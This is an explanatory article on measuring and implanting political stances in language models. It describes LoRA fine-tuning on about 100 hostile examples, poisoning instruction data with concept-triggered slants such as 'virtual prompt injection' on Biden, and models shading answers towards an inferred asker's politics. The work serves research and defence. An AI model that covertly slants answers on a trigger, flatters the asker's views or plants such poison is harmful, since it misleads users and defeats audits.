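# Stance shifts in language models: implanted slant, natural bias and how to tell them apart

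## What a stance shift is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of what came before. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them about politicians, wars and vaccines. The answers often carry a stance, which is a position or sentiment towards a person, group, policy or claim. A stance shift occurs when a model takes a given stance on the same questions more or less often than it did before. Somebody may have deliberately given the model slanted examples, or the developer may have issued a routine update with no political aim, and the two can look alike from outside.

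### Where a stance can enter

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage. The program processes a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next word well. If the text on a subject leans one way, the predictions tend to lean the same way.

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything developers do next to make it usable. They train it on example conversations and reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer, which builds somebody's idea of a good answer into the model.

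Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it as one part of post-training. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, can also fine-tune it.

During sampling, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next word and the software draws one, with no further learning. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely words. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a single answer is weak evidence of a stance. Measuring a stance requires counting how often each answer appears over many draws and many wordings of the question.

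### Bias, stance and propaganda

Headlines usually say "bias", the least exact of the available terms. When Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a test of even-handedness in November 2025, it conceded that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2.49 million writing requests on 212 political issues, defines issue bias more narrowly as a consistent tendency to express one stance on one issue. It adds that such a tendency need not be a fault, since few people want a chatbot that stays neutral on racism. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) drops the word "bias" because in the social sciences it implies a departure from rationality or fairness, and a position in a live political dispute is not in itself a distortion. A "stance" is the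 side an answer takes, whether or not that side is right.

Propaganda is a much stronger charge, because it implies a sender and a purpose, and transcripts alone cannot establish the purpose. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "propaganda-like behavior" only as an operational label for unusually uniform, one-sided answers that appear when a certain subject comes up and persist through rewording. Such a pattern can come from a deliberately implanted slant, from lopsided text on the web, or from the way sampling pulls answers towards an implicit ideal of the subject. The label is still unfortunate, because a hurried reader will read it as the accusation that Min and colleagues disclaim.

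### Rare triggers and everyday cues

Much of the older research on planted behaviour concerns backdoors triggered by a rare string. An attacker adds training examples that pair an odd sequence of characters with a chosen output, and the model behaves normally until a prompt contains that sequence. The oddity also makes the attack easier to detect, because a defender can search the data for out-of-place strings or for inputs that the model processes abnormally.

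A concept cue is an ordinary subject, such as a public figure or an ideology, whose mention brings out the stance. The defender has no odd string to look for. A singer's name occurs in countless harmless documents, and a filter strict enough to catch the planted ones would remove those too. The stance also does not depend on the name itself, since a user can ask about "the man who recorded that album" and get the same hostile reply. Defenders therefore have to examine the meaning of the answers rather than the characters in the prompt. Min and colleagues left string-based defences out of their comparison because they considered them ill suited to this case. Their reasoning is sensible, but it means they did not test how badly those defences would do.

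### The concept-conditioned shift

Min and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let M be the model, x a prompt, and A a target set of answers, for instance all answers that express hostility to a certain politician. Then

Δ = P(M(x) is in A | the concept is present in x) − P(M(x) is in A | the concept is absent from x)

A stance shift is measured as the probability that the model gives an answer of the target kind when the concept comes up, minus the probability that it does so otherwise. Both probabilities are computed over a set of prompts with controlled paraphrases, so that the result does not depend on one peculiar wording. The value lies between −1 and 1, and zero means the concept makes no difference.

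For example, a tester asks a model 50 questions about Senator Vale, an invented politician, and 40 of the answers are negative, a share of 0.80. The tester also asks 50 matching questions about other senators, and 10 of the answers are negative, a share of 0.20. The stance shift is the difference between the two shares, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is large.

A large shift can occur without tampering. Suppose the tester swaps Vale for a convicted war criminal and gets 49 negative answers out of 50. The shift is now 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, higher than Vale's, but nobody planted anything. The training text reflects the war criminal's terrible reputation. Real models behave this way. Röttger and colleagues found that domestic violence, the Holocaust and racial discrimination were among the issues on which GPT-4o-mini's answers were most uniform. The shift also depends on what fills the "absent" condition.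 If the tester had compared Vale with popular athletes, with a negative share of 0.05, the same 40 negative answers would have produced a shift of 0.75.

Min and colleagues call the quantity a descriptive estimand, meaning a number that describes behaviour without explaining it. In their audit, they flag subjects by other signals, namely how uniform a model's answers are and how much the model disagrees with its peers.

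### Before and after

To learn whether a particular change to the model moved its stance, the tester needs the model as it was before the change. The questions, the sampling settings and the method of scoring all stay fixed. A control topic, one that the change should not have touched, goes through the same procedure. Suppose Vale's critics have fine-tuned the model:

| Share of negative answers | Before | After | Change |
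|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Senator Vale | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Questions about other senators | 0.20 | 0.28 | +0.08 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.42 |

The control row is included because fine-tuning can make a model more negative about everything. Of the 0.50 change for Vale, 0.08 is this general drift, which leaves 0.42. The bottom row shows that the concept-conditioned shift changes by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.52. The two measures agree because the formula gives the level of the shift and the comparison gives the change in that level. A war criminal would score high in both columns, so the change would be near zero. With 50 questions in each cell, the estimate is rough. The 95 per cent margin is about 0.24 either way if the answers are treated as independent.

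Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. After they further pretrained RoBERTa, a small model of the time, on text from left-leaning Reddit forums, its score on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) fell from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts they produced were small. Min and colleagues also implanted a hostile stance towards a public figure, but the main gaps they report from that experiment compare the figure with control topics within the same tuned model. Part of such a gap could have existed before the tuning, so their separate checks on models they had not tuned matter.

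The questions have to stay the same in both rounds of testing because rewording them can itself change the answers. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, uses "stance shift" in a different sense, for the change in an answer when the prompt supplies an argument for or against the claim. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average change ranged from 0.48 to 1.44 points, with no change to any model's weights. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, swapped politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", and the answer changed sides in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for three closed ones.

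A clean before-and-after difference shows that the change to the model shifted its stance, but not whether anyone intended the shift. Outsiders often cannot make this comparison because they never had the earlier version.

### Forced choice

All of these numbers depend on first sorting the answers into negative and not negative. The easiest way is to have the model choose from a fixed set of options. The Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire that many researchers have used, has 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. No judge is needed to classify the answers, and the scores are easy to compare.

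Chatbot users rarely ask questions in this format, however, and the format changes the answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) first showed ten models the options without insisting on a choice. Even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and several models never or almost never picked one. The researchers then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write freely about the same statements while still taking a clear side. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. This suggests that the questionnaire answers partly reflected a habit of choosing "agree".

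Newer models show a similar split between formats. In the tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, multiple-choice and open-text scores for the seven open-weight models correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 per cent of matched cases. This agreement is far from random but too weak for a tester to switch formats halfway through a comparison.

The order of the answer options also affects the score. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the scoring rule of the Political Compass by submitting 372 random answer sheets to its website. They found that a program that always picks the first option scores +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian range. Averaging over reversed orders removes this artefact, but random answers then score exactly in the centre, so a score near the centre may reflect either moderation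 or noise. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports a likely case of noise. Models without post-training looked centrist on questionnaires, while three other methods found a very mild left lean. The results may have differed because the models' questionnaire answers were often incoherent.

A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, added one clause identifying the asker as a conservative Republican. Across six models, the share of survey items on which the models answered more like Democrats than like Republicans fell by 28 to 62 percentage points.

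The choice of questions also affects the result. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire of policy proposals but sided most with centre and centre-right parties when voting on 48 real referendums. Two models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendum proposals, both progressive and conservative, so testing them only on the progressive ones would have made them look right-wing.

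### Open answers and tone

Open answers are closer to real use, but they have to be read and classified. Röttger and colleagues used a language model to sort each text in *IssueBench* into five classes from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals. Compared with human labels, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.77, rising to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as one class. It almost never classified a pro text as con. The method therefore identifies the direction of a stance well but its strength less reliably, and it could obscure a change from mostly hostile to wholly hostile.

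The choice of prompt can also skew a stance estimate. Chalkidis found that fill-in-the-blank templates and more natural prompts gave systematically different estimates for the same model, most visibly when the request was neutral. Stance labels can be misread too. In a test on Swedish election issues, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that on 50 of 107 issues, most of Grok's texts were wholly "pro". "Pro" means agreement with the proposition as worded, and the propositions point in different political directions, so the count doesn't show whether Grok leans left or right.

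Sentiment ratings, typically from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), suit questions about public figures. But they measure tone, which can differ from stance. For example, an account of a famine may be grim in tone but favourable towards the relief agency. A tone rating would also miss the slant in a courteous answer that leaves out one side's facts. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) has judges look for four kinds of slant, including this kind of omission.

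### Pairs and judges

In a paired comparison, a person or another language model judges two answers side by side, without needing an absolute scale. Anthropic pairs requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and checks whether the model treats them differently. This check can miss a default lean, because a model that argues well for either side on request may still favour one when asked a neutral question.

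Judges also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was neutral in tone but did not engage with the request. The graders differed most on Llama 4's answers. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), one candidate judge, from Cohere, applied the rule on refusals backwards.

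Testers use language models as judges because there are too many essays for people to read. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes known faults in these judges, such as favouring an answer because of its position, its length or its origin in a related model. It also cites evidence that strong models from different companies make correlated errors, so three judges may provide fewer than three independent opinions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave its three judges a deliberately balanced text, and they placed it an average of 15.5 points to the left, on a scale where a plainly left-wing text scored 50.1 and a plainly right-wing one −62.3. Comparisons with human readers are more reassuring. The median rating of the judges used by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues correlated at 0.85 with that of human readers, though the readers were members of the research team and the two ratings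 fell on the same side only 80.5 per cent of the time.

How much such faults matter depends on the comparison. A judge that places balanced texts 15 points to the left will do so both before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting one score from the other largely removes the error, but a verdict based on a single round includes all of it. Subtraction cannot remove an error that fine-tuning changes. If the tuned model writes shorter answers only about Senator Vale, a judge whose scores are affected by length will record a shift even if the stance has not moved, and the mistake will not show up on the control topic.

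## Implanting a stance with a small set of biased examples

Fine-tuning can implant a stance in a model with little data. Min and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained four open-weight models on 100 hostile question-and-answer pairs about one public figure. Afterwards all four models gave mostly negative answers to new questions about that figure.

### How a small adapter changes a model

A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far and turns it into another list, which goes on to the next part of the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry, and with billions of entries that takes a lot of hardware. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, in *PoliTune* (2024), and Min and colleagues both used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them,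 known as an adapter:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is an original matrix with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the trainer chooses. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

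For an input x, the adapted matrix produces Wx + B(Ax). Ax reduces the input to r numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern appears in it, and B turns those numbers into a correction to the usual output, Wx. In the simplest case, r = 1, A could come to measure how strongly the text concerns the invented Senator Vale, and B could push the output towards disparaging words in proportion. On a question about bread, Ax would be near zero and the model would answer as before.

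Real adapters act on many matrices at once, and Min and colleagues' results do not depend on theirs being this simple. Still, the simple case explains how so few parameters can encode a stance. The model already has a representation of the person and a large stock of disparaging language, so the adapter only has to connect the two.

Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly. But a trainer can also merge BA into W and publish the merged weights, and someone who downloads them without having the original model can't tell what to subtract.

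### Why unseen questions move too

Each training example e has a loss L(e), which is high when the model assigns the example's answer a low probability. The gradient g(e) lists how the loss would change with each trainable number. One training step of small size η moves those numbers against the gradient, and the loss on a different example e′ then changes by approximately

ΔL(e′) ≈ −η g(e) · g(e′)

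The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Training on one example therefore makes another example's answer more likely if training on either would change the model in similar ways, even if the second never appears in training.

Suppose the training set holds 100 hostile answers about Senator Vale. The answers cover different topics, such as her votes, speeches and memoir, so the parts of their gradients that reflect those topics point in different directions and partly cancel. All 100 are hostile to Vale, so the parts that reflect this hostility add up. The trained model then gives a hostile answer even to a question on a new topic, such as her taste in architecture. Consistency matters more than the number of examples, because the effects of 50 hostile and 50 admiring answers would largely cancel.

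By the same arithmetic, training on disparaging answers about Vale might make the model more negative in general, because those answers resemble disparaging answers about anybody. Control examples on other subjects, with answers of mixed tone, counteract this because a model that disparaged everything would fit them badly. With these examples in the training data, a mention of Vale is the feature that best predicts a hostile answer.

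### One hundred hostile examples

For training, Min and colleagues combined the 100 negative pairs about the figure, whom they do not name, with 100 control pairs that gave balanced answers on unrelated topics. They then asked each trained model 100 questions about the figure's career, public statements, music and fashion, and 100 on other subjects. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the tone of every answer from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

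| Model | Rating, figure | Rating, other subjects | Gap | Negative answers about the figure | Positive answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 88% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 81% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 77% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 73% | 62% |

The table gives the second percentage for the last two models as a share of positive answers, as it is for the first two. The paper's wording makes both percentages for the last two models shares of negative answers, but that cannot be right for the second. If 64 per cent of Llama-2's answers on other subjects had scored 2 or lower, their average could not have exceeded 3.1, and it was 3.5.

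The hostility also had a recognisable style. About 92 per cent of the answers about the figure opened negatively, and 87 per cent used phrases that belittled achievements, such as "so-called innovation". Answers also brought up old controversies, even when the question did not concern them.

Min and colleagues call the DeepSeek model the most resistant of the four. Its gap is 0.8 points smaller than Mistral's, but only half of that difference comes from milder answers about the figure. The other half comes from its lower ratings of everything else, which is not resistance to the implant.

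To test whether fine-tuning with an adapter could by itself change a model's tone, the researchers trained a "null" adapter on the same schedule but shuffled the labels in the data about the figure. The shuffle presumably broke the link between the person and the tone, since swapping hostile answers among questions about the same person would have left the hostility in place. Models with the null adapter behaved like unmodified ones, and drift on questions about other subjects was at most 2 percentage points. The hostility therefore came from the content of the examples rather than from the training process itself.

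One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training examples and graded the answers, so the ratings may partly reflect that model's own standard for a negative answer. A grader from another company, or human readers, would have shown whether they did. This overlap is unlikely to explain much of the result, though, because 88 per cent of Mistral's answers were on the negative side.

### Half as much biased data

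In the main experiment, half of the training data was hostile. Min and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with hostile shares of 25 and 75 per cent, keeping the total number of examples fixed. If that total was 200, as in the main experiment, the two runs used 50 and 150 hostile examples.

| Hostile share | Rating, figure | Rating, other subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.20 | 3.63 | 1.43 |
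| 50% | about 2.2 | about 3.6 | about 1.4 |
| 75% | 2.22 | 3.73 | 1.51 |

The ratings do not support the researchers' interpretation of the slightly larger gap at 75 per cent as a more pronounced implant. With three times as much hostile data, the figure's rating rose by 0.02, and the gap grew only because answers on other subjects became more favourable. On a separate negativity score from 0 to 1, both sets of answers instead became more negative, rising from 0.70 to 0.79 for the figure and from 0.32 to 0.40 for other subjects, so the gap barely changed. The 0.08-point difference between the two rating gaps is also well within chance. If individual ratings typically lie about a point from their average, 100 questions per group leave each gap uncertain by almost 0.3 either way.

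More plausibly, the effect had already levelled off at the smallest number of hostile pairs tested. No run used 5 or 20 pairs, so the minimum that would work is unknown. Both extra runs also used the same model and the same person, and it might take more examples to shift a model's stance on someone whom its training text describes with overwhelming admiration.

### The missing "before" rating

Part of Mistral's 1.8-point gap may predate the training, but Min and colleagues don't report how the model rated the figure beforehand, so the size of that part is unknown. If the original model rated the figure at 3.8, like everything else, the implant accounts for the whole gap. If its ratings of the figure averaged 2.8, the implant accounts for only 0.8 points, and the other point was already there.

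The second case is plausible for at least one of the four models. The same paper's audit flagged untouched Llama-3.1-8B for giving only negative answers to a question about this figure. The researchers also report that audit scores stayed low for untouched models, which is hard to reconcile with that flag.

Comparison with the null adapter shows that the hostile examples caused a shift that the shuffled ones did not, but it does not measure the size of that shift on the five-point scale.

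*VISTA* (2026) supplies the missing before-and-after comparison, though for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It trained models to be hostile towards named subjects, one of them the aircraft maker Boeing. The share of negative answers rose from 7 to 85 per cent in LLaVA-1.5, from 5 to 71 per cent in InternVL2 and from 6 to 56 per cent in Qwen2-VL. When asked about a photograph of a Boeing factory, LLaVA described a major aerospace company before this training, and cost-cutting and crashes after it. In each model, the hostility did not spread to the four subjects that had not been targeted.

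These results make it much more likely that most of the gap in the text-only experiment was absent from the original model. They don't establish the size of the implanted shift, because the model's original stance toward a celebrity with a long record of controversy would differ from its stance toward an aircraft maker. There is good evidence that a small set of examples can implant a stance, but the figure of 1.8 points is best treated as an upper estimate for Mistral, unless the original model was more favorable to this person than to its other subjects.

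### What "stable" covers

Min and colleagues describe the implanted shifts as "stable", and their tests support this. The hostility appeared across 100 unseen questions about different aspects of the figure's life, and it hardly depended on the share of hostile examples.

The study did not test whether the implanted stance survives further training on ordinary data. This matters because people who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it for their own purposes, and a stance that vanished at that point would be a much smaller problem. The study also leaves conversations of several turns to future work, so it is unknown whether a user who objected to the first answer would get a fairer second one.

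Examples about cookery or programming have little in common with questions about a celebrity, so the dot products in the gradient formula would be close to zero and the implant might survive a lot of training on them. Balanced examples about the celebrity would directly counteract it. If 50 or 100 pairs can install a stance, a similar number may be enough to remove it, provided somebody knows which subject was targeted. The formula only covers small steps, so a long training run could erode the implant in ways the formula does not capture.

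### Spread from one political topic to another

The hostility implanted in these experiments spread little beyond its target, but political leanings spread more easily. In human writing, a right-leaning view on immigration often comes with right-leaning views on taxes and guns, so training a model on the immigration view can strengthen features that all three share.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They collected about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime and guns, economics, gender, immigration, race and science), each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on roughly 1,000 answers from a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. The score for a topic is the share of right-leaning answers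 minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to 1.

After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5's score went from −0.78 to +0.84 on economics and from −0.52 to about +0.35 on science, which has even less to do with race. Just 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama-2's scores on economics and race close to −1, while 100 right-leaning ones moved both scores to the right but left immigration almost unchanged. Training on 1,000 partisan answers still shifted the model when the researchers mixed them with about fifty times as many general-purpose examples.

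The slant did not always spread this way, though. The paper's opening drawing shows right-leaning training on immigration pushing a model's answers about guns to the right. GPT-3.5 did shift right on crime and guns, from −0.11 to +0.64, but Llama-2 shifted left, from −0.06 to −0.25.

The test probably exaggerated the shifts. Its prompt asked for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology" (left, right or neutral), so the scores measure which ideology a model picks when asked to display one. Someone who asks a plain question about interest rates may see a much smaller shift.

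GPT-4 wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it may also have been responding to a partisan writing style that carried over from topic to topic. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the Political Compass questions and a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. Right-leaning training still shifted GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 points, depending on the topic. It shifted Llama-2 by only 0.03 to 0.34 points, although left-leaning training still shifted that model by 0.52 or more. How far right-leaning training spreads to other topics in Llama-2 therefore depends heavily on the choice of test.

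Agiza and colleagues set out to implant a whole ideology. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums, then used a larger model to filter them and turn them into thousands of training examples. Training Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on these examples moved both models in the intended direction on the Political Compass.

The most useful finding is that training on posts arranged as answers to questions produced the intended lean, while training on unstructured posts did little. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same question also gave more coherent prose. Because the training data covered politics broadly, the experiment provides little evidence on whether a lean spreads from one topic to another. The second measure also rests on little data, because GPT-4 scored answers to only five prompts, one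 of which appears twice in the list.

### General and topic-specific neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of the spread inside the model. They worked with neurons, units that each produce a single number, the activation, at every word or word fragment. For each of the six topics in Chen and colleagues' data they trained one left-leaning and one right-leaning version of a model and ran both versions on the same text. Each neuron then received a score:

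s = √( average of (a_right − a_left)² )

where a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the two versions and the average runs over the words of the answers. A high score means that the neuron behaves differently in the two versions. The researchers kept roughly the top 5 per cent for each topic. Neurons that made the cut for all six topics they called general political neurons, and the remainder for any one topic they called topic-specific.

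The general group made up about 4.35 per cent of all neurons and the topic-specific group about 0.65 per cent, so training on race and training on science changed largely the same neurons. The label "topic-specific" is somewhat loose, since it includes neurons that qualified for five of the six topics. The high overlap may also come from the score's use of raw differences, because a neuron with large activations on any text could rank high for every topic even if it were unrelated to politics.

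Zhang and colleagues copied activations from a right-leaning version into the untouched model as it generated text. Copying the activations of the general neurons moved its answers to the right on all topics. Copying those of the neurons specific to one topic moved its answers mainly on that topic. This is better evidence than the scores alone because it tests whether the neurons affect the answers, not just whether the two are correlated.

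They then used the finding to limit spread. Their method, InhibitFT, blocks changes to the general neurons during fine-tuning and lets the rest of the model adapt. They measured spread as the typical change in score on the topics outside the training data:

R = √( average over the other topics of (score after − score before)² )

For Llama-3.1-8B, R fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on average. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20 per cent, but that figure matches the absolute drop of 0.21 points. The relative reduction is a third, compared with 35 to 40 per cent for the other three models, which have 3 to 7 billion weights. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not help Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of neurons matters.

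The benefit varied widely with the training topic. Spread from crime fell by about half in Llama-3.1-8B, but spread from science fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. Well over half of the average spread remained in every model, so the general neurons are at most one of several routes by which it happens.

When Zhang and colleagues widened the cut-off from 5 to 25 per cent, which blocks the original neurons and many more, the spread of the stance from crime in Llama-3.1-8B went back up from 0.43 to 0.70. They think the wider cut-off separates the two groups of neurons less precisely. But if the stance spreads through the general neurons, blocking a larger set that includes them should not restore the spread. Perhaps the stance spread by another path during training, or perhaps the results vary considerably from run to run.

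### Distant subjects and larger models

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports political effects from training data with little or no open politics. Some models were fine-tuned on narrow economic material with a left or right slant. When asked about Black people, a right-slanted model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, and less to discrimination. Left-slanted models showed some openness to political violence. Models trained on musical tastes also shifted politically. The researchers chose these answers as extreme cases and used leading questions to get some of them, so the answers illustrate how far the effect can spread but don't measure how often it does.

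A stance shift can also show in how a model responds to its users' opinions. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopaedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. In simulated debates, the original model and the Wikipedia copy more readily adopted the views of left-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy leaned towards right-wing users, especially the radical right. The Wikipedia copy served as a control, showing that training on just any encyclopaedia would not have had this effect.

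Nearly all of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to manipulate, because GPT-3.5 shifted most and GPT-2-XL, with 1.6 billion weights, shifted least. But these models differ in much more than size, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5. The fairest comparison is between the two Llama-2 models, which share their original training data. The 13-billion-weight model generally shifted less than the 7-billion-weight one. The researchers attribute this to the larger model's stronger initial left lean, which gave it little room to move further left.

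Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned copies of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy was trained on 99 examples in which the assistant names a team from the American South as its favourite, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry had predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

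Both copies changed a good deal, but in much the same way and with no clear lean. Both expressed more support for gun rights and for abortion than the original model did. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while the copies occasionally answered 1. When asked to explain such answers, the copies sometimes defended them, sometimes took them back and sometimes produced nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

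A small set of examples can change a 32-billion-parameter model's political answers without giving it a coherent ideology. Terry suggests that the copies may just have learned to state opinions, since every training example stated a blunt preference, while the original model usually denies having preferences. Training a third copy on equally blunt answers about a subject with no regional or political associations would have tested that explanation.

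## Biased examples hidden in data that others train on

In the experiments described so far, the people who chose the slanted examples also ran the training. An outsider who wants to slant a company's model doesn't control its training, so they have to get the examples into data that the company will collect. This is called data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data so that a model trained on them behaves as the poisoner wants.

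Attackers can plant biased examples in pretraining text, which developers gather from the open web in quantities too large for anyone to read. They can also target the much smaller collection of requests and good replies used for instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to do what it is asked. A single example has far more influence in the smaller collection, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that poisoning a later stage of training takes access that ordinary web users lack.

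### Model spinning

Early backdoors made a model produce a wrong output, such as a false label on a picture, whenever a trigger appeared. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described a subtler kind called model spinning. A spun model gives acceptable answers and slants them towards a chosen view only when a certain name or word comes up.

Spinning needs a task with several acceptable answers. If a model labels a plainly hostile film review "positive", an ordinary accuracy test will catch the error. But a news article has many fair summaries, some more positive than others, and a model can consistently produce the more positive ones and still pass the test. Questions on contested topics also have several acceptable answers, so an implanted stance is harder to catch than an implanted mistake.

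The main experiment used BART, a summarising model with 140 million weights, and BBC news articles. Training rewarded a positive tone, as judged by a second model, when the trigger word was present. The share of positive summaries rose from 41 to 65 per cent for articles with the trigger and stayed at about 40 per cent for articles without it. The accuracy score fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

That score, ROUGE-1, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, and does not measure whether the summary is true or sensible. One spun summary, which reported the escape of "a badass lion", scored slightly higher than the original model's summary of the same article. Translation leaves less choice of wording, and accuracy fell further there, with the score for German to English dropping from 39.4 to 32.1. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this partly to the short texts, in which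 one changed word can alter the meaning.

In these tests the attacker controlled the training. The researchers also added slanted summaries to a dataset and trained a clean model on it in the normal way. Positive summaries then rose by 12.5 points, about half as much as in the other tests, even though the slanted summaries made up 28 per cent of the enlarged dataset. This suggested that poisoning somebody else's data takes many slanted examples to produce a modest slant.

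### Virtual prompt injection

Instruction-tuned models turned out to need far less. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, defined the behaviour they were after as follows, where x is the user's request and p is an instruction of the attacker's choosing:

M(x) = the reply to "x followed by p", if x concerns the chosen topic
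M(x) = the reply to x alone, otherwise

The instruction is "virtual" because nobody types it when the model is in use. If p is "Describe Joe Biden negatively", a user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets the answer the model would have given had the prompt included those words. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) classifies this under "concept poisons" because the trigger is a concept cue.

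Yan and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early open assistant made by training Llama on 52,002 instruction examples. They replaced a small share of these examples with requests about Biden paired with slanted replies, trained the model as usual, and had ChatGPT grade its answers to 200 new requests. Without slanted examples, none of the answers were negative. With 26 slanted examples, 26 per cent were negative, and with 52, or 0.1 per cent of the data, 40 per cent were. With 520, the share rose only to 44.5 per cent.

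The levelling-off occurs because some of the test requests are for plain facts, such as which president Biden served under, and leave no room for hostility. Even OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the slanted replies, gave negative answers to only 44 per cent of the same 200 requests when the instruction was openly attached.

Only seven of Alpaca's own examples mention Biden, so the slanted examples outnumbered the rest on this subject by about seven to one, even though there were only 52 of them among 52,002.

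The planted slant was mostly limited to Biden. Negative answers rose by 1.5 percentage points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 for Donald Trump. However, the clean model was already negative in 35.5 per cent of its answers about Trump and in none about Biden. A tester who saw only the answers would have found the natural bias against Trump not much weaker than the planted bias against Biden.

### Why abortion moved least

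Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI and abortion as topics, and with positive as well as negative slants. The table gives the share of answers with the intended tone when 1 per cent of the data was slanted. The last column shows how text-davinci-003 answered when openly told to lean that way.

| Topic and slant | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Openly instructed model |
|---|---|---|---|
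| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 44% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 34% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 97.5% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 98% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 83.5% |

The model's stance on abortion moved least in the negative direction, by 22 points, compared with 66 for OpenAI. The researchers suggest this is because the model had learned a great deal about abortion from decades of argument in its pretraining text, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject that a few examples could redefine.

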